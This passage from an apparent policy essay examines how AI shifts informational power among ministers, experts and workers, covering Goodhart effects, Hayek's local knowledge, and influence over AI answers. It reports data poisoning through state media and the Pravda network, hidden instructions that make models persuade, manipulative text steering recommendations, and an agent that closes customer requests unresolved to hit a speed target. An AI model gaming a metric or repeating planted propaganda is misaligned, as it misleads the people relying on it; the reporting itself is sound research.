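The clearest reports of substitution concern private clients. AI specialists told the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, in *خبراء* ("Experts", 2026), that some entrepreneurs and investors now use AI for feasibility studies and market analysis. This is expert opinion rather than a count of lost contracts, and it is weak evidence about ministries.

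### Performing for the dashboard

Marwala spends most of his article explaining why better information is not enough. He writes that "information symmetry is not intelligence symmetry", because a board member, a regulator and a data scientist can understand the same dashboard very differently. A director who can't question the system's reports just depends on an algorithm instead of a manager. Managers and workers also learn what the system measures and adjust their behaviour to suit it. This illustrates Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

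Suppose each worker on a telephone helpline answers 20 calls a day, spends 15 minutes on each and solves 16 of the callers' problems. The board installs an AI system that tracks the number of calls and rewards workers who answer more. The workers cut each call to seven and a half minutes and answer 40 a day, but solve only 12 problems. The board sees output double, while the number of problems solved falls by a quarter. The 28 callers whose problems weren't solved may ring again, which pushes the number of calls up further. The workers know all this, so they still have an advantage over the board.

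Something similar happened at Amazon in 2026, according to a Financial Times account cited in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). The company tracked how much employees used its AI tools, and some ran trivial tasks to raise their totals. Amazon had told staff that the figures would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching anyway. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* much the same story. The engineer wanted to avoid appearing to use too little AI, not to top the rankings.

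Replacing the workers with AI would not necessarily solve the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an AI agent that, when told to resolve customers' requests quickly, closes them without resolving them. Better measurement could help more. The helpline's board could have an AI system read every transcript and judge whether the caller's problem was solved, which is harder to fake than a short call. An unexpected check is even harder to prepare for, so the case for low-cost checking is stronger for a surprise study of the road contractor's costs than for a dashboard that shows people the number their pay depends on.

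### Whose decisions improve

The person with formal authority is usually the first to benefit from better information. A minister who finds 2 million of padding in a flood defence budget can build more defences or give the money to political friends. Whether the public gains depends on who can find out what the minister did and who can act on it.

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) raises this objection about the American presidency. Nearly 3 million people work for the executive branch, and no president has been able to supervise them all. Officials could delay orders or interpret them loosely, and often they didn't know what the president wanted. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, thinks these obstacles limited presidents more than the Constitution did. An AI system trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo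 against the president's likely wishes. He asks whether the friction that reformers want to remove is "a feature, not a bug".

According to *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026), sending information up to a single AI system that advises the president would be a larger change. Most current limits on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which presidents are not legally bound to follow themselves. DiNapoli, an army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, also warns that a system inclined to flatter could create an echo chamber in the Oval Office. In that case, removing the gatekeepers would not improve the advice the president receives.

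Access to AI systems matters as much as their quality. In *AGI and the division of powers within government*, a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether opposition parties and election challengers could use the best systems if these were expensive or secret. The question is more pressing in the Gulf, where the governments that Mahroum expects to regain control of their analysis face few checks at home. Tech Policy Press has warned that AI could entrench authoritarian rule there.

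Rozenshtein rejects one possible reply, which is that voters choose presidents and ministers but not officials, so taking power from officials makes government more democratic. That argument is weak if AI also makes it harder for voters, courts and legislators to see what the president is doing.

Shulman replies that everyone else should have good advisers too. He thinks that if even 5% of voters asked an honest AI which party would leave them better off, and voted accordingly, politicians would have to take notice. Watchdogs could "check a billion claims", and rival parties could audit the same AI systems or train their own. If those systems gave the same answers, neither side could easily dismiss the answers as propaganda. Citizens might not even need AI as good as the government's, because checking an argument is often easier than coming up with one. Shulman hopes that a weaker system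 could cross-examine a stronger one and catch it lying. That would partly answer Kulveit's worry that states will always have better AI than citizens, but only where the government has to give its reasons, since citizens can't question a decision that stays secret.

Caputo would make agencies keep a file on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, tests and changes, and would have courts trust only agencies that audit their systems properly. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, would require Congress to approve advanced AI before the executive branch uses it in the functions most open to abuse. These remedies are sensible, but they need new laws, while presidents can start using AI now. Rozenshtein notes that a president can veto a bill that limits presidential power. The Supreme Court weakened an existing safeguard in June 2026, when it ended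 Congress's long-standing power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president.

Shulman offers fewer solutions for authoritarian states. A ruling party could use AI to make its officials more loyal, and might end up with leaders who believe its propaganda. He suggests that companies in freer countries refuse to supply systems for this, but admits that refusal will not stop a government that can download a capable model and run it itself.

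## The view that decision-makers will go on needing informed people

Pessimists and optimists about AI both tend to assume that it can find out most of what officials, experts and workers know. Other writers doubt this, or think that knowing the answer is only part of what a good adviser provides. They give three separate reasons: some useful knowledge is never recorded, advice has to persuade people as well as be right, and organisations change slowly and usually want a person to answer for a decision.

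### Half-empty ships and silent experts

In the 1930s and 1940s, some economists believed that a central board with enough information could plan a whole economy. The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could have enough. A panel of experts might well hold the best scientific knowledge, but a lot of useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. A shipper can make a living by knowing about such ships, although each fact is worthless a week later.

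Hayek wrote that this kind of knowledge "cannot enter into statistics", because anyone who compiles statistics has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter a great deal to the decision. He also thought a central board would be too slow, because circumstances change daily and the opportunity would have passed by the time the board had collected the facts and issued its orders.

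Hayek says less about incentives. Other people can benefit from someone's local knowledge only if that person makes the decision or actively cooperates with whoever does, so people need a reason to use what they know. He thought market prices gave them one. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of firms use less of it, mostly without knowing why. A ministry has no such price for what its officials know, so the minister has to ask them and may not get a full answer.

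In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote about knowledge that people are unable to put into words, rather than knowledge they choose to withhold. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks but can't use them until they have practised at the bedside. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of him walking.

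A cyclist could not explain how to balance, even for a large reward. The shipper could describe the half-empty ship in one sentence, but would probably lose the profit by doing so. A better way of recording or learning what people do might capture the cyclist's skill, but it won't give the shipper a reason to reveal what they know.

### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

The Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?* concludes from Hayek that even an all-powerful language model could not cope with dispersed information. His argument about records does not support so strong a conclusion, because he was writing about statistics, which leave out the details. An AI system can read the original emails, invoices and photographs, which still contain those details.

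Polanyi's argument has a similar gap. Gulick, in *Glossary of Polanyi’s Terminology*, quotes his remark that apprentices who watch a master pick up rules the master doesn't consciously know. AI systems also learn from examples, so nobody has to put the skill into words first. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, conclude that AI has "arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox", though the systems usually can't explain to people what they have learned. (Experiments on capturing workers' know-how, which a later section describes, give some idea of how far this goes.)

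Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, turn this into a formal reply to Hayek. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, such as the managers of cafés in a chain. Each café is worth nothing without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood. As long as managers cannot pass that knowledge on, they should own the cafés, because owners could still profit from it if they fell out with headquarters and so have more reason to learn what local customers like.

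If AI lets the knowledge travel, headquarters can own it along with the cafés and run them all together. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of that value a manager could get without headquarters. In a chain of N similar cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of K at once, central ownership is sure to be better if

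λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 21 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can follow only seven of them, central ownership is guaranteed to be better when joint direction multiplies the value of effort by more than 3.66. If an AI system lets headquarters follow all 21, that threshold falls to 1.22. By 2025, AI models could take in hundreds of pages at a time, so the number of cafés headquarters could follow was rising quickly. Mrs. Fields Cookies did something similar in the 1980s with much simpler software, which told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

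This is a strong answer to Hayek's points about records and speed, but it is weaker on incentives, because the model assumes that headquarters can own local knowledge as soon as the technology allows it. A till records every sale whether the manager likes it or not, but when a regular customer mentions that her firm may take its office parties elsewhere, headquarters will find out only if the manager passes it on.

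Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that AI systems do worse on rare cases, which supply little data to learn from, and that people are still better at reading a face or handling an awkward object. They expect these human advantages to shrink. They also point out that some people may simply want a human to decide.

AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local branches. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their chapter, notes that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In many franchises, the head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while local staff follow a manual. A restaurant owner with a good AI system could forecast demand and manage stock without the franchise. The specialists at head office would then be the ones to lose informational power.

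### Advice that people will follow

An adviser can know the right answer and still have no effect. The economist Joshua Gans (2025) examines this in *AI as Strategist* with a thought experiment about a firm that gets its strategy from an AI system. A strategy here is a small set of choices that guides everyone else's decisions. The firm earns more if each decision suits the market, and still more if its decisions fit together, as when a luxury brand has a factory that can make luxury goods.

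A strategist with control simply imposes a choice. A strategist with only influence recommends one, and the manager responsible either follows the recommendation or relies on personal judgement. Gans calls the chance that the manager follows it "agreement". Each person or system also has a level of confidence, which the model treats as the chance of being right. With influence alone,

chance of a right decision = agreement × strategist's confidence + (1 − agreement) × manager's confidence.

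Gans assumes that AI does best where there is plenty of data and a clear measure of success, and that people do best where there are few precedents and the decision depends on judgement. He illustrates this with a manufacturer that has to organise its supply chain and decide whether to enter a new market. Managers follow the AI's advice 85% of the time on the supply chain but only 40% of the time on the new market. For a human strategist the figures are 70% and 80%. Putting his numbers into the formula gives these chances of a right decision:

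| Decision | Manager alone | AI advises | AI decides | Human strategist advises | Human strategist decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 80% | 88.5% | 90% | 76.5% | 75% |
| New market | 60% | 64% | 70% | 76% | 80% |

Giving the AI control over the supply chain adds only 1.5 percentage points, because managers nearly always take its advice anyway. Giving it control over the new market adds six points. Gans's main result is that an AI system needs formal authority least where its analysis is best, because people will follow it without being told to. His full calculation also counts the benefit of coordinated decisions, which makes control matter more where agreement is low.

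The numbers are invented, but they show how much agreement can matter. If the AI were always right about new markets but managers still followed it only 40% of the time, they would make the right decision 76% of the time, the same as with a human strategist who is right 80% of the time. In the supply chain row, managers follow the human strategist 70% of the time and do worse than if they had ignored the advice. People who know less can still keep their influence because others trust them. The manager in Pettigrew's computer purchase benefited from the same kind of trust.

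Gans admits that his division between data and judgement comes partly from stereotypes about machines and people. That division already looks doubtful in forecasting, where AI now competes closely with professional teams on questions that have few precedents. Managers who see an AI system succeed will probably follow it more often, and Gans notes that it could explain a strategy to every department head at once, which no chief executive has time to do. A board that loses patience with its managers can also give the AI control, and then it matters much less whether the managers agree with the AI.

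The need for agreement protects advisers most when a decision-maker depends on many people to carry out the decision. A minister reforming hospitals needs doctors to cooperate, so a respected doctor's support is useful even if an AI wrote a better plan. An investor choosing shares, by contrast, doesn't need to convince anyone else. Evidence that people follow an AI's advice on hard questions of judgement as readily as a trusted colleague's would be enough to show that this protection had gone.

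### Slow organisations and open-ended questions

Even a convincing AI system has to fit into organisations designed for people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than the technology will. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, while clinical trials still take years.

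They do not want every existing job and procedure to survive. They criticise people who treat professions as fixed, and cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of resistance that holds back progress. Their argument is mostly about timing. A slow organisation may keep its advisers for another ten years because nobody has changed the procedure, but that wouldn't show that anyone needs what the advisers know.

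Their claim about what AI can do is more helpful to information holders. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones, where someone has to decide what to look for and when the answer is good enough. For example, whether a bridge can carry 40 tonnes is fairly verifiable, but whether the town should build one at all is a much more open-ended question.

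The evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent the main questions from two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and further computing credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the graders firmly rejected both of its papers, scoring them two and one out of six.

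The agent understood the questions and proposed approaches much like the researchers' own. But it tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half its budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, it mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. An experienced colleague would have told the agent to start again, and people expect that kind of judgement from such a colleague.

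Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different company's model and found nearly all of the same failures. But Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and agents had already beaten human experts at some research tasks with a fixed score. If newer agents start writing papers that the original authors would accept, this evidence for the gap will no longer hold.

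The test also doesn't show how much a decision-maker would need a human expert to spot bad work. The researchers who ran it could judge the papers in detail because they had spent months on the same questions, and few ministers are in that position. However, the AI reviewers found many of the same faults and never recommended accepting either paper. A minister who asked a second AI system to check the first one's work might at least have learned that it wasn't good enough, even if neither system could improve it.

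### Someone to answer for the decision

When a decision goes wrong, people want to know who made it and why. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect that some laws may go on requiring human oversight, and that many people will still want a human judge to pass sentence or a human pilot to land the plane. Gans also suggests leaving people in formal control for the sake of accountability, even where the AI gives better advice. (The legal requirements themselves belong to a later section.)

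But this mainly protects the person who decides, not the people who inform them. Suppose a judge has to sign every prison sentence, and an AI system starts recommending the length. The judge keeps the formal authority, but the probation officer who used to write a report on each defendant may lose all influence. If the judge approves every recommendation, the judge has lost real authority too.

A judge who expects to be blamed for a bad decision has a reason to check an AI's advice, and may still want to hear from someone who has met the defendant. That gives the probation officer some influence, but only if the meeting reveals something the court's files don't. Holding judges accountable is therefore not enough by itself to preserve the officer's influence.

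### Which part of the job AI takes over

Some people could become more valuable because AI does part of their work. Autor and Thompson argue that the effect depends on whether a machine takes over the easier or the harder parts of a job. They compare American accounting clerks and inventory clerks, both of whom did a lot of routine work in 1980.

Software took over accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic, and left them with problems such as difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work. Over about four decades, the clerks' wages rose by 39% and their number fell by 32%, so their total pay fell by only about 5%. Inventory clerks lost the harder work, such as tracking stock and calculating prices, and kept the counting and shelving. Their wages fell by 13%, while their number rose by 175% because many more people could do the job.

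Pay and influence are different, but both depend on how hard someone is to replace. A manager with a puzzling set of accounts now has fewer clerks to turn to, and each has knowledge that the software lacks. Autor and Thompson studied 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018 and found that wages rose by 18% when the expertise a job required went up by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much jobs differ.

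AI could help some workers in a field and hurt others. It saves senior programmers from writing routine code, which leaves them more time for design, but writing that code was the main skill that junior programmers had to offer. Doctors could lose influence if AI takes over diagnosis, while nurses with AI tools could gain some. Autor and Thompson also warn that working alongside AI may be only a temporary advantage. In chess and Go, teams of people and machines briefly beat either one alone, until the machines improved enough to do better without help. Autor and Thompson are confident that most adults will still have fairly familiar jobs in 2030, but much less sure about 2040 and 2050.

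### What would refute the view

A fair test would compare decisions made with and without consulting informed people. For example, a health ministry could give every district the same AI system and have managers in half of them also consult nurses and clinic heads. The other managers would rely only on the system and routine clinic records. The trial would have to last several years and include something unexpected, such as a flood or an outbreak, because local knowledge matters most when circumstances change.

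If the districts that consulted nobody did just as well, and their staff carried out the decisions just as willingly, the view would be wrong about that kind of work. If those districts did worse, the ministry would still need its nurses and clinic heads. But they would have influence only if managers realised this and asked them, and a ministry that had already stopped asking might blame the worse results on the flood.

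## The view that influence passes to those who shape what the AI says

A ministry that stops consulting its nurses and relies on an AI system still gets its information from people. Engineers trained the system, a company wrote its instructions, and strangers wrote the web pages it reads. On this view, any informational power that officials and experts lose passes to anyone who can influence the system's answers, much as it passed to the manager in the computer purchase Pettigrew studied.

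### Four points at which people can change an answer

Suppose a health minister asks an AI system whether to ban disposable vapes. The system's general knowledge comes from its training data, which consists largely of web pages. Many developers take these from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. The developer decides which pages to keep, but anyone who publishes online can add to the pages it chooses from.

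The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and gives it standing instructions that users normally don't see. A firm that builds a product on the model, or a ministry that adapts it, can add its own instructions.

The system also retrieves documents for recent or specialised matters. The search company decides how to rank web pages, website owners decide what the pages contain, and officials decide which of the ministry's files the system can open.

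Finally, the minister, or more often the official who types the question, shapes the answer by choosing what to ask. Asking "Would a ban reduce vaping among children?" will produce a very different briefing from asking "How many shops would a ban close?" If the minister asks for a list of options, everyone who influenced the answer also has some agenda control, in the RAND model's terms.

### The companies that own the models

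Developers have the most control, because they choose the training data, write the main instructions and often run the search. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation, looked at what this means for Britain, whose government relies on models built in the United States and China. Dunn interviewed dozens of officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, most of them anonymously. They described AI systems that draft officials' emails, summarise ministers' briefings and compose speeches for the House of Commons. An act of parliament contains text from a language model. For the 2025 Spending Review, which divides public money among departments, the government used AI to analyse the departments' bids.

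Dunn asked someone who had worked at the highest level on the government's use of AI whether the models might reflect the politics of the people who control them. This person took the worry seriously and described a "war" between the engineers who build models, the billionaires who own them and the politicians who want to control them. Their answer is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that an owner has changed a decision. There is clearer evidence that AI's supporters inside government have gained influence from these systems without owning one. The Spending Review gave £2 billion to AI while requiring large cuts from departments, and an adviser who had argued for AI had been fairly confident of a good result.

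An experiment shows what an AI's owner could do by deliberately using it to influence opinion. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported one proposal on each of four subjects: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each subject, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, three of which discussed the proposal with a model for three minutes before answering. The first group talked to a model that had leaned left or right on the subject in earlier tests and was left to behave as it normally would. The second talked to the same sort of model with a hidden instruction to argue for its side. The third talked to a model instructed to present both sides, and the fourth, a control group, had no conversation.

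Overall, participants moved 3.5 percentage points towards the side of the model they had talked to. Studies of American campaign advertisements have typically found effects of about one or two points, though on votes rather than policy opinions. But the hidden instruction accounted for the whole shift among participants. Models with the instruction moved people 10.6 points further than models without it, and neither the models that behaved naturally nor the balanced model had a detectable effect.

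So a bias that a model picks up by chance in training may matter less than many people fear, while an owner who adds a short instruction can shift opinions substantially without users knowing. Aldahoul and colleagues measured opinions straight after a single conversation. They expect most of the change to fade, but they note that people return to the same assistant repeatedly, which could renew the effect. Nobody has run the same test on ministers, who have staff to argue with them.

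Owners can also change a model's political lean. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three families of models before and after the stage that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Most of the raw models were near the political centre, but all three chatbots gave answers close to those of strong Democrats. Developers control that stage, so they could push a model in a different direction. xAI has acknowledged that a change to its Grok chatbot steered it towards a particular political topic. Governments can also tell companies how their chatbots should answer. Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive answers, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

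### Governments that write the training data

A government can also influence models it neither owns nor regulates by writing text they are trained on. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how this works in China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some of what newspapers print. They compared scripted articles, and others from an official news app, with the Chinese part of an open training dataset. About 1.6% of its documents shared long passages with the state's texts, roughly 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

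Waight and colleagues trained a small open model on more of this text to see whether its answers would change. Training on only 6,400 scripted articles made its answers more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. When they asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes, while the retrained model's answer rejected the idea and cited the "people's democracy".

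Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in two languages. GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose languages are each spoken mostly in that one country, answers in the local language were more favourable to governments with more control over the media. This result is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been mostly unintentional. Now that governments know about it, they have a reason to influence models deliberately.

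Experts who keep their knowledge out of AI training data may protect their income but leave their subject to state media. Waight and colleagues note that good publishers are making their work harder to collect, while governments give theirs away. People who use smaller languages are probably the most exposed to state media's influence on AI. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur.

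### Companies that write for AI answers

Firms also want AI systems to describe them favourably, and consultants now sell help with this. Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means changing web pages so that AI systems use and cite them more. An interest group could do the same with a page about job losses from a vape ban.

The paper that named generative engine optimization (GEO) appeared in November 2023, and people still quote its finding that GEO can raise visibility by up to 40%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) explains what this figure measured. The researchers had a model answer a question from five web pages they supplied. When they added quotations to one page, its share of the answer rose from 19.3% to 27.2%, with text near the start counting for more. Because the model was given the page, the test could not show whether a search would have found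 it. The five shares added up to 100%, so any gain for one page reduced the others' combined share.

Later tests were less encouraging for the consultants. In a 2025 replication that Martinez describes, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant gain, and gains shrank as more competitors used the same methods. In another test, which included the search stage, rewriting the main text of pages made the system less likely to find them, and final citations fell by about 6%.

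Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, followed real systems for 90 days and collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions. Pages with a list of frequently asked questions, which GEO consultants often recommend, had 18% more citations overall, but no advantage over other pages on the same website. Popular websites use these lists more. Pages were cited more if their titles and paragraphs closely matched what people ask. But for ChatGPT, the features of a page explained only 2.8% of the variation in citations within a website, while the results of the system's own searches explained 32%. The company that runs the search therefore has much more influence over which pages are cited than the people who write them.

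Being well known also helps. Almost half of the times ChatGPT named a brand, it cited no page in support. If the same is true of policy questions, a well-known trade association will have an advantage over a new charity, whatever either puts on its website. But Chen and Koudas studied home internet and business software, and nobody seems to have done a comparable study of questions that legislators ask. Martinez's survey suggests an opening for lobbyists, since it found that when sources conflict, models tend to favour text that answers the question directly over text with marks of credibility such as scientific references.

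Dishonest methods can be more effective. In one experiment, text designed to manipulate AI systems made them recommend a fictitious camera 59% of the time, up from 34%. Developers can defend against this by comparing independent sources and giving less weight to pages that look unreliable. According to Martinez, one method of reordering search results cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80%. But a filter strict enough to stop every promoter would also penalise small firms that describe their products honestly.

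### Websites that hardly anyone reads

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the American Sunlight Project recalls concluding that the network's main audience was machines, because its pages were so unpleasant to use. The project called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing false stories in bulk so that language models will repeat them.

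Estimates of how often this works range from 5% to 70%. The monitoring company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a critical study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tested four chatbots the following month, and only 5% of 416 answers supported such claims. In July 2026 the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about stories from a different Russian outlet, one under EU sanctions. About one in six supported the stories and 52% refuted them, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. In October, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported that two newer models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers.

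Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. In the Harvard study, nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came in reply to narrow questions that no reliable outlet had covered, a gap researchers call a data void. The Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose topics of this kind, so its 70% and the earlier 5% could both be right. Most people will rarely ask such questions, but officials may ask them more often because their work involves laboratories, minor politicians and distant mines that newspapers ignore.

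Getting false stories into training data is harder to do and to reverse. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found that the Common Crawl web archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny part of the archive's billions of pages, and being in the archive doesn't guarantee an effect. DFRLab got one large open model to reproduce an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, but could not get the same model to reproduce anything from another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that campaign's pages. DFRLab concluded that success varies a lot and often depends on chance.

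Russia evidently thinks it is worth trying to shape what AI says. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises leaked documents, first reported by Bloomberg, from a Russian firm under Western sanctions. One plan involved more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. The documents show intent, but a contractor with quotas to meet has good reason to exaggerate what the pages achieve.

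A developer can block known propaganda sites from search results at any time, but the only sure way to remove propaganda's influence from a trained model is to retrain it, so it is better to exclude the material before training. The developers of the TildeOpen model excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Lists of banned sites miss copies posted elsewhere. Waight and colleagues found that only 12% of the documents matching Chinese state texts came from known government or news sites. Data voids can be fixed more simply by having someone reliable write about the subject, though that work needs funding.

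### Flooded consultations

Governments often consult the public before making decisions, and anyone who can imitate the public can mislead a minister without influencing an AI model. Nay showed how cheap this might become in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), in which a language model picked out bills that affected particular companies and wrote letters to the bills' sponsors. Its first letter for a drug company warmly supported a bill to lower drug prices. After Nay added a reminder that the company wanted profits, the next letter asked for changes that would help the company.

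The British government consulted the public on disposable vapes in October 2023. It received 118,756 responses, of which 90,835 were automated, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*. All but two of the automated responses opposed restrictions. Officials threw them out after noticing that they came at high speed from a few internet addresses and used much the same wording. Of the remaining responses, 79.6% supported restrictions, but support would have appeared to be about 19% if officials had counted every response.

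Researchers couldn't establish who was responsible. They describe the case as AI interference, but a fairly simple program could also produce thousands of near-copies. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well officials would detect responses that were all worded differently.

Deciding what to do is harder when real people send the responses. In 2026, customers in Philip Morris shops could scan a code and use an AI tool to respond to an EU consultation on tobacco, Eunews (2026) reported. Only one of the tool's eleven main suggestions favoured stricter rules, according to Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*. The French campaign group adds that in at least 50 cases the tool inserted arguments the customer hadn't chosen. Those insertions are misleading, but the tool otherwise resembles the form letters that companies and charities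 have used for years. The Critic argues that 18,480 responses to an EU consultation on tobacco taxes are no sign of a conspiracy, because the taxes would affect tens of millions of people.

In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggests letting each citizen respond only once. That would stop one person from sending 90,000 responses, but it wouldn't stop a company from helping 90,000 customers send one each. It would also require identity checks, which would put some people off.

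Disclosure rules help officials weigh what honest companies tell them. The British consultation asked respondents to declare any links with the tobacco industry, and 307 of the nearly 28,000 whose responses counted did so, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. But whoever sent the automated responses was unlikely to fill in the declaration truthfully.

Some British institutions limit what they will read. Ombudsmen have capped the length of complaints, and one MP's office no longer answers campaigns that let people send a ready-made letter with a click, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. These limits save time but may hurt people with real grievances who needed AI to explain them.

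Flooding officials with copies of one argument does the most damage where they count opinions. Officials looking for new facts mainly lose time, because ninety thousand copies contain no more information than one. They increasingly use AI to save that time, including a British government tool that sorts responses into themes. Whoever sets up the tool influences what ministers hear about the public. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies parliament, wants governments to declare when and how they use AI in this work. She also wants people to check the results.

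### Rival models and sceptical users

Competition ought to limit all these kinds of influence. If one company's answers are slanted, customers can switch to another's, and sceptical users can compare the two. This works where systems draw on different sources. In an audit that Martinez cites, Bing Chat and Perplexity had only 26% of their cited websites in common, so a firm that gets into one system's answers may be missing from the other's. Models from different regions also rate political figures differently, according to *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. An official who consulted an American and a Chinese model would therefore notice some of the slant in each.

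Competition helps much less where the systems share a weakness. The two models in the Global Disinformation Index's test came from an American company and a French one, and they repeated contested or false claims in 70% and 71% of answers. Checking one model against the other would have helped little, because hardly anyone else had written about those topics. Aldahoul and colleagues put the questions from 1,019 real political conversations to models from five companies. The answers varied, but all five models leaned left overall, and nearly all leaned the same way on subjects such as criminal justice and inequality. A ministry that has built its procedures around one supplier also can't switch as easily as someone who uses AI through a web browser.

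Scepticism about AI seems to offer limited protection against its influence. In the persuasion experiment, people who knew AI well, distrusted it or followed the news widely were not measurably harder to influence. Participants shifted their views less when a model argued against their own party, but Aldahoul and colleagues had expected otherwise and call for a replication. They did not test telling people about a model's slant beforehand, so a clear warning might still help.

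Few people check sources either. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which only 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked on a source it cited. A minister's staff have more reason to check than someone shopping for broadband, but checking sources only reveals problems with what the answer includes. An official can't notice that a briefing on vapes leaves out the best study of children without knowing that the study exists. A ministry that has let its specialists go may have to learn about the study from outsiders, and the outsiders who know the research best may work for vape companies.

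## What happened when earlier technology gave decision-makers their own information

The four views disagree about what happens to information holders who lose their monopoly. They may lose their influence for good, find something else that decision-makers need to know, or lose influence to whoever runs the new source. Advanced AI is too new to provide much evidence about which is most likely, but since the 1950s, computers and monitoring devices have been showing decision-makers what their subordinates know.

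### A forecast about middle managers

In 1958, large companies were installing their first computers, and the fashion in management was to give employees more say. That year, in the Harvard Business Review article "Management in the 1980s", Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that large companies would centralise control again. They expected computers and mathematical planning methods to thin out middle management by the late 1980s, and top managers to do more of the creative work.

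Middle managers were vulnerable to computers because they spent much of their time collecting figures from below, combining them and passing them up. Their superiors relied largely on these reports to know what was happening in the factory, so middle managers controlled the flow of information as well as supervising workers. A computer that compiled the figures could give top managers that information directly.

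For over twenty years, there was little evidence that Leavitt and Whisler were right. In the 1960s, computer specialists promised executives a single system containing all the information they needed to run a company, but nobody managed to build one. The promise still helped the specialists, who came to treat information as their territory.

*Middle Management Downsizing*, a 1997 article in Management Science, reported that nearly all Fortune 1000 firms said they had downsized since the early 1980s, and that information technology was often blamed. But earlier research had found that information technology increased the number of middle managers, and thirty years of studies had produced no consistent answer about its effect on their numbers.

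Both results could be right if the effect depends on who decides how a firm uses its computers. If senior managers decide, they can use the computers to manage without middle managers, but if middle managers decide, they can find new work for their own departments. Leavitt and Whisler were right that many firms would shrink, but it is much less clear that computers were the reason.

### Managers who treat information as currency

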